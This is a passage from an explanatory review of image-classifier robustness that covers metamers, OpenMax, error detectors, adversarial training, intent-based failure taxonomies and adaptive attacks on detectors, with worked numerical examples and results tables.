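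In one experiment, 22 people sorted photographs and metamers generated from five ImageNet networks into 16 categories. Metamers that matched an early layer were easy to recognise, since early layers keep most of the picture. For the latest layers, recognition was close to chance (6.25%) and many of the images looked like noise, although the networks classified them as reliably as the original photographs. Recognition declined in the same way when a second group of 21 people was tested with metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. It also declined for networks trained without labels, so the labels aren't the cause.

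Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too. Their success closely tracked people's, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that affect both people and other networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this with its finding that matching one image to several networks at once made it more recognisable, presumably because the search could no longer rely on the quirks of a single network.

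Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable. In the two experiments that tested this, each with 20 people, partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor explains after setting other factors aside) was above 0.85. Training with random changes of the same size did not make metamers more recognisable. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31, with $p = 0.099$). Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted adversarial images about equally well, yet people recognised one version's metamers much more often than the other's. A network can therefore become less sensitive to harmless changes without becoming much more sensitive to important ones.

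A metamer from a late layer meets the definition of a fooling image whenever the original photograph got a confident label. It also exposes a limit on detectors. Suppose that a detector computes a score $S$ from a layer's features $e(x)$, as the Mahalanobis distance does. If the photograph $x$ and the metamer $x^*$ have the same features, then

$$e(x^*) = e(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad S(e(x^*)) = S(e(x))$$

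If a metamer's activations exactly match a photograph's at some layer, any score computed only from that layer or later ones, such as confidence or the largest logit, is the same for both images. No threshold on such a score can reject the metamer while accepting the photograph. In practice the match is only approximate, which may leave a small difference for a detector to find. Otherwise, the detector must use earlier layers or the pixels.

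## Can one defence cover all four?

A developer who adds a separate defence for each kind of failure has to tune, run and update all of them. Karunanayake and colleagues argue for a single defence instead. It would need less computation and maintenance, and follow the security principle that the simplest mechanisms are the easiest to secure. They also expect adversarial images and unknown objects to share some patterns, so learning about one would help with the other.

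They call this aim unified robustness and define it by two conditions, one for the classifier $f$ and one for a detector $g$:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is in-distribution} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The definition requires that no slight alteration change the label and that the detector flag every input from outside the training distribution. It leaves out ordinary misclassification, because a classifier that labels a certain hammerhead "great white shark", and keeps that label under every slight alteration, meets both conditions.

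Rejection is the right response only to the unlisted fish and the synthetic pattern. A defence that only rejects can prevent harm from all four failures, but it never labels the altered and misclassified hammerheads correctly. OpenMax, the replacement for softmax that Bendale and Boult proposed in 2016, is one such defence.

### How OpenMax works

OpenMax compares an image's logits for all classes with the pattern typical of a class. A real hammerhead also raises the logits for great whites, whales and large fish, and leaves those for birds and baseballs low. Someone building a fooling image for "hammerhead" raises one logit and has no reason to reproduce the rest of this pattern. A fish that belongs to none of the classifier's classes, or a hammerhead altered to pass as a scuba diver, may also produce an unusual pattern.

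The preparation uses only training images that the network labels correctly. For each class, Bendale and Boult average the logits of these images, which gives a list of 1,000 numbers for ImageNet. They then measure how far each image's logits lie from the average and fit a Weibull curve, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. In an example included with their code, the network labelled 1,224 of a class's 1,300 training images correctly, so the curve describes the 1.6% of those 1,224 that lie farthest from the average.

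The curve turns a distance $d$ from the average of class $j$ into an outlier probability:

$$F_j(d) = 1 - e^{-(d/\lambda_j)^{\kappa_j}}$$

The fit determines $\lambda_j$ and $\kappa_j$. It also shifts the distances, but this version leaves out that shift. If $\lambda_j = 10$ and $\kappa_j = 4$, a distance of 3.8 gives an outlier probability of 0.02, and a distance of 12.3 gives 0.90.

For a new image, OpenMax then takes four steps:

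1. Rank the classes by their logits and select the top $\alpha$. Bendale and Boult use $\alpha = 10$.
2. Multiply the logit of the class at rank $i$ by $\omega = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} F(d)$, where $d$ is the distance to that class's average. The top class can lose up to 90% of its logit, the second up to 80% and the tenth nothing.
3. Add up everything removed and make it the score of a new class, "unknown".
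4. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose that three classes have logits of 10, 4 and 2. Softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.997. To keep the arithmetic short, let OpenMax reduce only the top class, by the full outlier probability. If that is 0.9, the top logit falls from 10 to 1 and "unknown" gets a score of 9:

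$$P(\text{unknown}) = \frac{e^{9}}{e^{9} + e^{1} + e^{4} + e^{2}} \approx 0.992$$

With an outlier probability of 0.02, the top logit falls only to 9.8, and the top class keeps a probability of 0.997. The 90% limit in step 2 makes little difference here, since "unknown" would still get 0.98 in the first case.

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change softmax's output, but it can change OpenMax's. For example, the logits 0, −6 and −8 produce the same softmax values as 10, 4 and 2. But when the top logit is 0, OpenMax has nothing to remove from it, so "unknown" and the top class tie at just under one half, however far the image is from the class's mean activation. OpenMax therefore works only if the top logit is well above zero, which training with softmax doesn't guarantee.

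The formula for $\omega$ printed in the paper has $e^{-(d/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$, which is $1 - F(d)$, where it should have $F(d)$. In the example, the printed formula would remove 98% of the typical image's top logit and reject the image, but would accept the unusual one with a probability of 0.992. This is almost certainly a slip, because Bendale and Boult write that the Weibull cumulative probability, which rises with distance, is the core of the rejection estimate. The open-source library pytorch-ood, which has its own version of OpenMax, also uses the score of "unknown" to measure how unusual an image is, and this only makes sense if the score grows with distance. *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2020) prints the same incorrect formula.

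### What OpenMax rejected

In the shark figure, OpenMax separates the real hammerhead from the other three images, which plain confidence could not do. The real hammerhead keeps its label, and its probability changes only from 0.57 to 0.58. The probability of "hammerhead" falls from 0.98 to 0.00 for the synthetic pattern and from 0.25 to 0.10 for the unlisted fish. The altered hammerhead, which softmax labelled "scuba diver", becomes "unknown" with a probability of 0.49. After Bendale and Boult blurred this image slightly, OpenMax labelled it "hammerhead" with a probability of 0.79, so in at least one case a rejection led to the correct answer.

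The main test used the 80,000 images described earlier, a mix of known classes, unknown classes and fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of them correctly than softmax with the best confidence threshold, and 9,847 more than AlexNet with no threshold. A simple threshold therefore gives about two thirds of OpenMax's improvement over plain AlexNet. Bendale and Boult also tried the 1-vs-set machine, an older method that uses two parallel borders, on the same logits. OpenMax had an F-measure of 0.595 and the 1-vs-set machine 0.407, on a score that combines both kinds of error and is 1 for a perfect system.

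OpenMax rejected fooling images much more reliably than photographs of unknown classes. Bendale and Boult blame this on unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. For example, the network labelled an underground train "streetcar" with a softmax probability of 0.52, and OpenMax raised this to 0.64. OpenMax also made new mistakes on known classes, such as rejecting a mushroom that softmax had correctly identified with a probability of 0.999.

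The number of distances used to fit the Weibull curve controls this trade-off. With more than 20, OpenMax rejected more unknown and fooling images, but it also rejected so many photographs of known classes that its overall score fell. The developer has to choose this number, how many class scores to reduce, and the final threshold. Bendale and Boult chose them using sample images from unknown classes. *GHOST* (2025), an open-set method that Boult helped develop, has no such settings. It fits a bell curve to each feature of each class, and its results show that performance can differ greatly from class to class.

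The evidence is thin for the other two failures, misclassified and adversarial images. Bendale and Boult noticed that OpenMax often rejected photographs that AlexNet had misclassified, especially those with several objects, but they didn't measure how often. In the picture of the agama and the jeep, OpenMax rejected "agama", the official label, and gave "jeep" a probability of only 0.26. When they cropped the picture around each object, it accepted both labels. They left adversarial images out of the test because the score would have depended on which ones they made. The altered shark is a single example, and its target class, scuba diver, is unlike a shark.

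### Images that imitate the average

Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only in the space of logits. OpenMax accepts any image whose logits are close enough to a class average, whatever the image shows. They argued that this would be hard to exploit, because an attacker would have to match the relative scores of the other 999 classes as well as raise one. They hoped that any image with such logits would also look like the class to people.

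A year later, Rozsa and colleagues, with Boult as a co-author, showed that it was easy to match all the scores without making the image look like the class. Their attack moves an image's logits $v(x)$ towards any chosen list $t$ by following the gradient

$$\nabla_x \, \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| t - v(x) \|^2$$

and repeats this for up to 500 steps, until the classifier returns the target label. They tried two kinds of target on GoogLeNet. One was an extreme list, with 100 for the target class and −100 for every other class. The other was the class average that OpenMax itself uses. They started from the same twelve images as before and aimed at every other ImageNet class in turn. The table gives the share of target classes that the attack reached.

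| Starting image | Softmax, class average | OpenMax, extreme list | OpenMax, class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight photographs | 96.9–100% | 64.5–91.0% | 97.2–100% |
| Two patterned fooling images | 95.0–97.9% | 72.9–81.8% | 94.7–98.2% |
| Two images of random noise | 95.0–96.1% | 75.3–79.3% | 95.1–95.6% |

OpenMax offers some protection against an attacker who only raises the target class's score. It offers almost none against an attacker who aims for the target class's average logits. Those attacks succeeded 94.7% to 100% of the time, with changes as hard to see as those that fooled softmax. Rozsa and colleagues expect that an attacker without OpenMax's own averages could do about as well with the average logits of a few correctly classified photographs.

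The attack was easier than it would have been against the full method. Rozsa and colleagues left out OpenMax's final confidence threshold, so the classifier returned whichever class had the highest probability, and they stopped the attack as soon as the target class ranked first. One stingray image, which OpenMax had recognised with a probability of 0.92, became a "goldfish" with a probability of only 0.29, which a threshold of 0.3 would have rejected. An attacker could continue past that point to raise the target's probability, but this experiment doesn't show how often that would work.

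The result matters for any defence that checks whether an image's internal numbers look typical. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images had unusual logits because the search that produced them didn't select for typical ones. OpenMax did well on these images in 2016 partly because they were made to attack softmax.

### A flat border between right and wrong answers

Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, replaced OpenMax's hand-designed distance with a second classifier that learns the difference from examples. They took a trained network and collected two groups of images, those it had labelled correctly and those it had got wrong. The second group contained misclassified photographs, corrupted photographs, images from unknown classes and adversarial images. For each image, they joined the features from the second-to-last layer, $e(x)$, to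 the softmax values sorted by size, $p_{\text{sorted}}(x)$. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat border that separates two groups by the widest margin:

$$s(x) = w^\top \begin{bmatrix} e(x) \\ p_{\text{sorted}}(x) \end{bmatrix} + b$$

The detector flags an image if $s(x)$ is positive. Corrupted photographs that the network gets wrong count as misclassified images, so the detector covers three of the four failures. It doesn't cover fooling images, which are patterns made by a search that people can't recognise.

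On ImageNet, the detector's AUROC for the whole mixture was 0.941, compared with 0.881 for plain confidence. At the threshold that caught 95% of the errors, it also flagged 28% of the correct answers, while confidence flagged 47%. Gorbett and Blanchard report higher scores for two smaller datasets, 0.973 for CIFAR-10 and 0.957 for Tiny ImageNet, but those networks had already been trained on outside images through outlier exposure. For networks trained without it, the scores were 0.969 and 0.931.

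The shared detector failed on images made with one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). The classifier gave these images nearly 100% confidence, above its average for correct answers, while its average confidence for the other kinds of error was below that. A single flat boundary couldn't separate both groups from the correct answers. Gorbett and Blanchard conclude that PGD images need their own detector, and a separate one found them easily.

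Separate detectors didn't always help, however. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest alteration that changes the label. On ImageNet, a detector trained specifically on one version of this attack flagged 44% of correct answers to catch 95% of the altered images, compared with 32% when using the classifier's confidence alone.

The greater difficulty is that the detector learns from examples of each kind of failure, and a developer won't have examples of every kind that will occur. Gorbett and Blanchard measured the effect of this by training detectors for CIFAR-10 on three kinds of error and testing them on the fourth. The last column below shows how well plain confidence, which needs no examples of errors, did on the same kind of image in their main experiment.

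| Kind left out of training | AUROC with examples | AUROC without examples | Plain confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign attack | 0.999 | 0.822 | 0.830 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.945 |
| House numbers (unknown classes) | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| Misclassified photographs | About the same as without | 0.863 | 0.930 |

Gorbett and Blanchard take this as evidence that the detector generalises to new kinds of error with some loss of accuracy. The comparison with confidence suggests a less favourable reading. Without training examples, the detector was clearly better than confidence only on house numbers. It was about level on corrupted photographs and on the attack, and worse on misclassified photographs. Most of its advantage on unfamiliar attacks disappears without training examples. An "other" class made of known unknowns has the same limit.

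A related problem affects the scores for corrupted photographs. The main test compares corrupted images that the network got wrong with clean images that it got right, so a detector could score well by detecting corruption rather than error. Gorbett and Blanchard checked this on CIFAR-10 by training a detector to separate corrupted images that the network got right from those it got wrong. The detector's AUROC was 0.956, so the features contain information about the errors as well.

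Their experiments also show that the kinds of failure look different inside the network. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier could separate one kind of error from another with an AUROC between 0.935 and 1.0, compared with 0.52 to 0.68 for confidence alone. A single flat boundary can still have all the failures on the same side, because there are many ways to place it in a space of about 2,000 dimensions. A common detector therefore hasn't necessarily found anything that the failures share. It may have learned where each group lies, which would explain why its performance fell when one group was missing.

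Gorbett and Blanchard expect an attack on the features themselves, like the one on OpenMax, to defeat their detector too.

### Two scores instead of one

If errors on known classes and images of unknown classes look different inside the network, a system could use a separate score for each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, test this idea. Their system accepts an answer only if both scores are high enough:

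$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{ID}}$$

The first score estimates whether the image belongs to one of the known classes, and the second estimates whether the label is right. An ordinary photograph of a hammerhead labelled as a great white might pass the first check and fail the second. If the classifier confidently labels a fish outside those classes, the image might fail the first check even though the label passes the second.

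To evaluate such a system, they test known and unknown images together. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all known images that the system accepts and labels correctly. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 known images correctly, and the test set also contains 50 unknown images. If the system accepts everything, precision is 80/150, recall is 80/100 and F1 is 0.64. If the two thresholds let through 70 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 12 unknown images, precision rises to 70/90, recall falls to 70/100 and F1 rises to 0.74.

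Li, Sha and colleagues combined plain confidence with many other detectors, one at a time. These are some of their results for DeiT-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. The last two columns give the area under the risk-coverage curve, which counts every accepted unknown image as an error (lower is better).

| Scores used | F1, near unknowns | F1, far unknowns | Area, near | Area, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
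| Confidence | 70.55% | 79.05% | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| OpenMax | 67.06% | 77.73% | 0.405 | 0.248 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.60% | 78.12% | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| Confidence and OpenMax | 70.70% | 79.60% | 0.239 | 0.093 |
| Confidence and Mahalanobis distance | 70.56% | 79.26% | 0.226 | 0.077 |

Used alone, OpenMax performs worse than the plain confidence score it was meant to replace. The 2016 results may differ because this network is newer and the test includes no fooling images, which OpenMax handled best. Used as a second score alongside confidence, OpenMax gives the highest F1 in the table, though the gain is well under one percentage point.

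Adding the second score, the Mahalanobis distance, to confidence reduces the area by about a fifth for far unknowns but by only about 6% for near ones. Near unknowns, such as an unlisted shark, would therefore remain a problem.

Two scores can't do worse than one on these measures, because Li, Sha and colleagues use the best pair of thresholds for the test images, and setting one threshold very low switches that score off. A fairer test is to choose the thresholds on one set of images and apply them to another. Li, Sha and colleagues did this with a network trained on CIFAR-100. They chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unknown images, then tested them using handwritten digits as the unknown images. The second detector in this test was ReAct, which limits unusually large features.

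| Thresholds chosen on | Confidence only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 24.4% | 24.9% | 26.0% |
| The test images themselves | 27.2% | 30.3% | 31.9% |

Both scores together still gave the best F1, by 1.1 percentage points. But choosing the thresholds on the wrong kind of unknown image lowered the combined system's F1 by 5.9 points, far more than the second score had added. The best confidence threshold for the test was 0.371, and the one chosen in advance was 0.927. A developer who doesn't know which unknown images will arrive can't avoid this problem by adding more scores, and each new score brings another threshold to set.

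The system covers ordinary misclassification and unknown classes. Li, Sha and colleagues didn't test it on adversarial or fooling images.

### Does training against one failure help with the others?

All these methods add something to a network that has already been trained. A developer could instead train the network against one failure and hope that it also gets better at handling the others.

Better general training helps with both failures that Li, Sha and colleagues study. Their recipe, SURE+, blends and distorts the training pictures, favours solutions where small changes to the weights matter little, and averages the weights over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With confidence as the only score, F1 rose from 67.4% to 70.7% with near unknowns and from 57.0% to 61.4% with far ones. Adding the best second score to the ordinary network raised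 F1 by only 0.3 points with near unknowns and 2.1 with far ones. This supports Vaze and colleagues' view that a better classifier is usually better at rejection.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a more reliable network, though. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised accuracy slightly, to 77.8%, but lowered F1 to 66.0% and 55.6%.

Training against adversarial images is a harder case, because it teaches the network to keep its answer when an image changes slightly, but the network should give no answer for an unknown object. Shao and colleagues tested attacks on images of both known and unknown classes. They trained networks on six CIFAR-10 classes, treated the other four as unknown and used OpenMax to reject images of unknown classes. The fast gradient sign attack reduced the AUROC for detecting unknown classes from 0.812 to 0.515, which is close to guessing.

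Their own defence starts with adversarial training and adds three parts. Extra layers smooth the network's features to remove the attacker's noise. A decoder has to rebuild the clean picture from the features of the altered one, so that the features keep more than what it takes to tell the known classes apart. The network also has to recognise how far the picture has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), which encourages it to learn the structure of objects. With this defence, the AUROC under the same attack was 0.791, almost as high as for the ordinary network on unaltered images. Under PGD, a stronger attack, it was 0.706.

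Shao and colleagues also removed parts of the defence to see what each one contributed:

| Network | Test images | AUROC for unknown classes | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 0.837 | 92.7% |
| Ordinary | Altered | 0.459 | 8.6% |
| Adversarial training only | Altered | 0.661 | 69.9% |
| Full defence | Altered | 0.696 | 72.8% |

Adversarial training alone provides most of the benefit, and the three extra parts add 0.035. Although the network never sees an unknown class in training, adversarial training evidently helps with unknown objects that an attacker has altered.

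Results on other data were weaker. For house numbers, with six digits known and four unknown, the attack reduced the AUROC from 0.913 to 0.564, and the full defence raised it only to 0.714. In another experiment, all ten CIFAR-10 classes were known and the unknown images came from other datasets. When these were cropped ImageNet pictures, the F1 score was 78.9% without an attack and 4.7% under PGD. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 35.2%, and the full defence raised it to 46.5%.

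Even these figures may be too favourable. An image of an unknown class has no correct label to attack, so Shao and colleagues pushed the image away from the label the network predicted. An attacker who wanted the system to accept such an image would instead lower the score for "unknown" directly, or imitate a class average, as Rozsa and colleagues did.

These tests gave the defended networks only altered images, so the results also don't show whether adversarial training makes them better or worse at rejecting ordinary photographs of unknown objects. One reason to expect them to be somewhat worse is that networks learn to resist attacks partly by ignoring fragile patterns, some of which might help to distinguish an unlisted shark from a listed one.

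Adversarial training has mixed effects on the remaining failures. Ford and colleagues found that it reduced errors on images with random noise, so it can help with some ordinary misclassifications. But Bunzel found that robust networks were less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary networks of the same design, which means more misclassifications in everyday use. Schott and colleagues found that an adversarially trained digit classifier still gave high confidence to meaningless patterns, so it remained vulnerable to fooling images.

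Training against unknown classes doesn't reliably protect against attacks either. Gorbett and Blanchard compared ordinary networks with networks trained by outlier exposure, using confidence as the detector for both.

| Images to detect | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | Tiny ImageNet, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (unknown classes) | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.876 | 0.999 |
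| Misclassified photographs | 0.930 | 0.927 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| Fast gradient sign attack | 0.830 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.720 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, $\ell_2$ | 0.982 | 0.752 | 0.908 | 0.823 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.916 | 0.817 | 0.855 | 0.815 |

Outlier exposure made the detection of unknown scenes almost perfect but left the detection of ordinary errors about the same or slightly worse. All four scores for the Carlini–Wagner attacks were lower with it, while the fast gradient sign attack was much easier to detect on one dataset and much harder on the other. Gorbett and Blanchard took all these networks already trained from earlier work, and the two in each pair may have differed in other ways, so outlier exposure may not have caused the lower scores. A direct test would be to train the same network with and without the outside images and then attack both versions.

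## What makes a failure malicious?

A hammerhead photograph altered to pass as a scuba diver gets the same wrong label whether a researcher or a saboteur submits it, because the pixels are identical. Karunanayake and colleagues nevertheless distinguish adversarial images from other changes in appearance by the "malicious intent" behind them. Researchers who meant no harm made nearly all the adversarial images in the experiments described so far.

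### Intent, search and harm

It helps to ask three questions about a failure. Did somebody want the system to fail, against the interests of its owner or other people? Did somebody find the image by searching against a model? Did the failure hurt anyone? Almost any combination of answers is possible.

| Case | Malicious intent? | Search against a model? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher alters a hammerhead photograph in a laboratory | No | Yes | No |
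| A car's vision system takes a white trailer for bright sky | No | No | Yes |
| A fraudster in a wig passes a face check | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fraudster in a mask fails the face check | Yes | No | No |
| Somebody alters a banned picture until a filter accepts it, then posts it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker can also exploit failures that nobody engineered. Suppose a port uses a classifier to stop shipments of hammerhead. A smuggler who notices that it labels some hammerheads "great white shark" can keep shipping those. If another protected species isn't on the classifier's list, the smuggler can ship that one too. The first failure is an ordinary misclassification, and the second comes from an open-set image.

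*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example by intent, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles an image that the model handles correctly. This definition covers the wig, which a definition based on a search and a slight alteration leaves out. But people can apply the second definition without knowing anyone's motives.

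Searching for an image that a classifier gets wrong is a matter of degree. A seller who tries ten photographs of a product before a marketplace's filter accepts one has run a small search, perhaps without thinking of it as an attack.

### Two taxonomies and a law

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) sorts failures by intent. It gives engineers, lawyers and policymakers one list of both attacks and accidents, which they previously had to look up separately. The list has 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and 6 unintended ones. Many entries don't involve misleading images. The intentional failures include tampering with training data and copying a model by querying it, and two of the unintended ones concern systems that learn by trial and error.

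The four kinds of image fit the list unevenly:

| Kind of image | Closest entries | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misclassification | Natural adversarial examples, common corruption, incomplete testing (all unintended) | Well for blurred or unusual pictures, less well for a plain error on a typical photograph |
| Open-set image | Distributional shift (unintended) | Partly, since no entry mentions unknown classes |
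| Adversarial image | Perturbation attack, adversarial example in the physical domain (both intentional) | Well, if an attacker made it |
| Fooling image | None | A perturbation attack modifies an existing input, and a fooling image needs none |

The physical-domain entry covers any input that a malicious person sends solely to mislead the system, so a printed fooling pattern would qualify. Its examples are a 3D-printed rifle that a classifier labels a turtle and glasses that defeat face recognition.

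When failures are sorted by intent, the same picture can fall into two categories. Siva Kumar and colleagues give a stop sign knocked down by the wind as an example of incomplete testing, an unintentional failure. If a vandal knocks the sign down to cause a crash, the car's camera records the same scene, but the failure is intentional.

They also ask whether each attack breaks a traditional rule about access to a computer system. Seven of the 11 don't, including the two that use altered images. In those two, the attacker submits a picture as a legitimate user would, so a record of unauthorised access wouldn't reveal the attack.

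*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only attacks and excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. Of the four kinds of image, only adversarial images clearly fall within its scope. They come under "evasion", in which an attacker modifies an input to a finished model to change its answer. The guide classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, which is more useful for planning a defence than a plain list. A developer would need another source for failures like the unlisted fish.

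European law makes a similar division. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It lists adversarial examples, described as inputs designed to make a model err. That wording also covers fooling images, since it doesn't require an original picture. An unlisted fish that turns up by chance would fall under the first paragraph, while the smuggler's deliberate use of one would probably fall under the second. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for most of these systems until December 2027 at the latest.

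### A frequency and a worst case

Intent matters technically because it changes which images arrive. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on image $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. For accidental failures, a developer wants to know the average over the images $D$ that occur in ordinary use. For an attacker who can submit any image in a set $A$, a single failure anywhere in the set is enough:

$$\text{average case: } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[F(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \max_{x \in A} F(x)$$

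A developer can estimate the first quantity by collecting pictures and counting errors. The second is 1 if $A$ contains even one bad image, however rare. Finding such an image proves that the second quantity is 1, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of randomly chosen bad images, and an attacker can submit 1,000 different ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

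$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

If an attacker tries 1,000 images on a detector with a measured miss rate of 1%, about ten should get through. The attacker can then submit one of those repeatedly, and a detector that always gives the same output for the same image will miss it every time. The 1% miss rate is still correct for random images, but it no longer describes the images the detector receives.

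The independence assumption can overstate the attacker's chances, because a detector that rejects one picture will probably reject close copies of it. But the example also assumes that the attacker guesses blindly. With a miss rate of one in a million, the chance that at least one of 1,000 blind guesses succeeds is only about 0.1%. A real black-box attack uses each answer to choose the next image, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Limiting the number of queries helps against such attacks, but not against an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model and submits it once.

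Robust accuracy lies between average-case and worst-case performance, because it uses the worst permitted alteration of each photograph but averages the results over all the photographs. The best ImageNet network has a robust accuracy of 62.1%, so an attacker who must alter one particular photograph may fail, but an attacker who can choose the photograph can succeed with any of the other 37.9%.

Gilmer and colleagues add that much depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers choose a method without regard to the defender's model, their images follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect examples and train on them. When the method depends on the model, every new defence changes the images, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. Testing a detector only on images from known attacks measures its performance against the first kind of attacker only.

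### Detectors that the attacker knows about

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial images against three kinds of attacker. One doesn't know that the detector exists, one knows everything about it, and one knows how the developers trained it but can't see the trained detector. An attacker who knows the defence and searches for inputs that defeat it is called adaptive.

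Their basic attack looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x')$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is high until the network returns the label the attacker wants, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. To evade a detector as well, the attacker has to include the detector's output in $\ell$.

Carlini and Wagner attacked one detector, a second network that scores each image, by adding an imaginary class called "altered" to the classifier. Its logit is the classifier's largest logit multiplied by $1 + Z_D$, where $Z_D$ is positive if the detector flags the image and negative if it doesn't. If the largest logit is 10, the logit for "altered" is 15 when $Z_D$ is 0.5 and 5 when $Z_D$ is −0.5. An ordinary attack that aims for "scuba diver" now has to get past the detector too, because otherwise "altered" would have the highest logit.

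The table shows results for three detectors on handwritten digits. Without a detector, the average change needed was 2.05, measured as straight-line distance.

| Detector | Share caught when the attacker is unaware | Success of an attacker who knows the detector | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class trained on adversarial images | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
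| Disagreement when parts of the network are randomly switched off | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

The first two detectors look excellent against an unaware attacker but don't stop attackers who know about them. All ten failed against the fully informed attacker. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The third detector in the table came closest to working. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the imaginary-class method, it still caught 60% of the images. They found that their attack's loss varied too much in size for any value of $c$ to work well. Their replacement attacked several fixed versions of the network at once and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have seemed fairly robust. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector made the necessary change five times larger, but people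 still couldn't see it.

Another detector measured how closely an image's features resembled those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the photographs they came from. The attack on OpenMax exploited a similar weakness by producing images with logits close to a class's average.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking for a sign of weak tests that they call hardness inversion. An attacker with more freedom can do whatever a restricted attacker can. If a defence scores better against an attacker who sees the whole network than against one who sees only its answers, the stronger attack must have missed inputs that fool the network.

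### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection has a limited advantage over correct classification, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. If a system labels an original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within distance $\varepsilon$, then one can build a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels every version within $\varepsilon/2$.

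The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on the image. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within distance $\varepsilon/2$ for another image that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and an attacker has altered a hammerhead photograph by up to 4/255. If the system rejects the altered image, the search covers all images within 4/255 of it. These include the original photograph, so there is at least one acceptable image to find. Any accepted image the search finds is at most 8/255 from the original, and by assumption the system either rejects such an image or labels it "hammerhead", so the label is correct.

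The search in step 2 is far too slow for practical use, but the theorem can be used to check published claims. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 in $\ell_2$ distance. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The main reason was that most of the tests used fixed attacks.

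This doesn't prove that the 12 claims were false. If slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, which is possible, a good detector would imply nothing surprising. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Stronger attacks had already broken several of the detectors, which supports this view.

The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a slow detector robust at $\varepsilon$. Allowing rejection can therefore double the size of the change a system withstands. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

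The proof requires an original image with a correct label, so it doesn't show how hard it is to reject fooling images or unknown objects. It also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the area they cover, which doesn't obey it.

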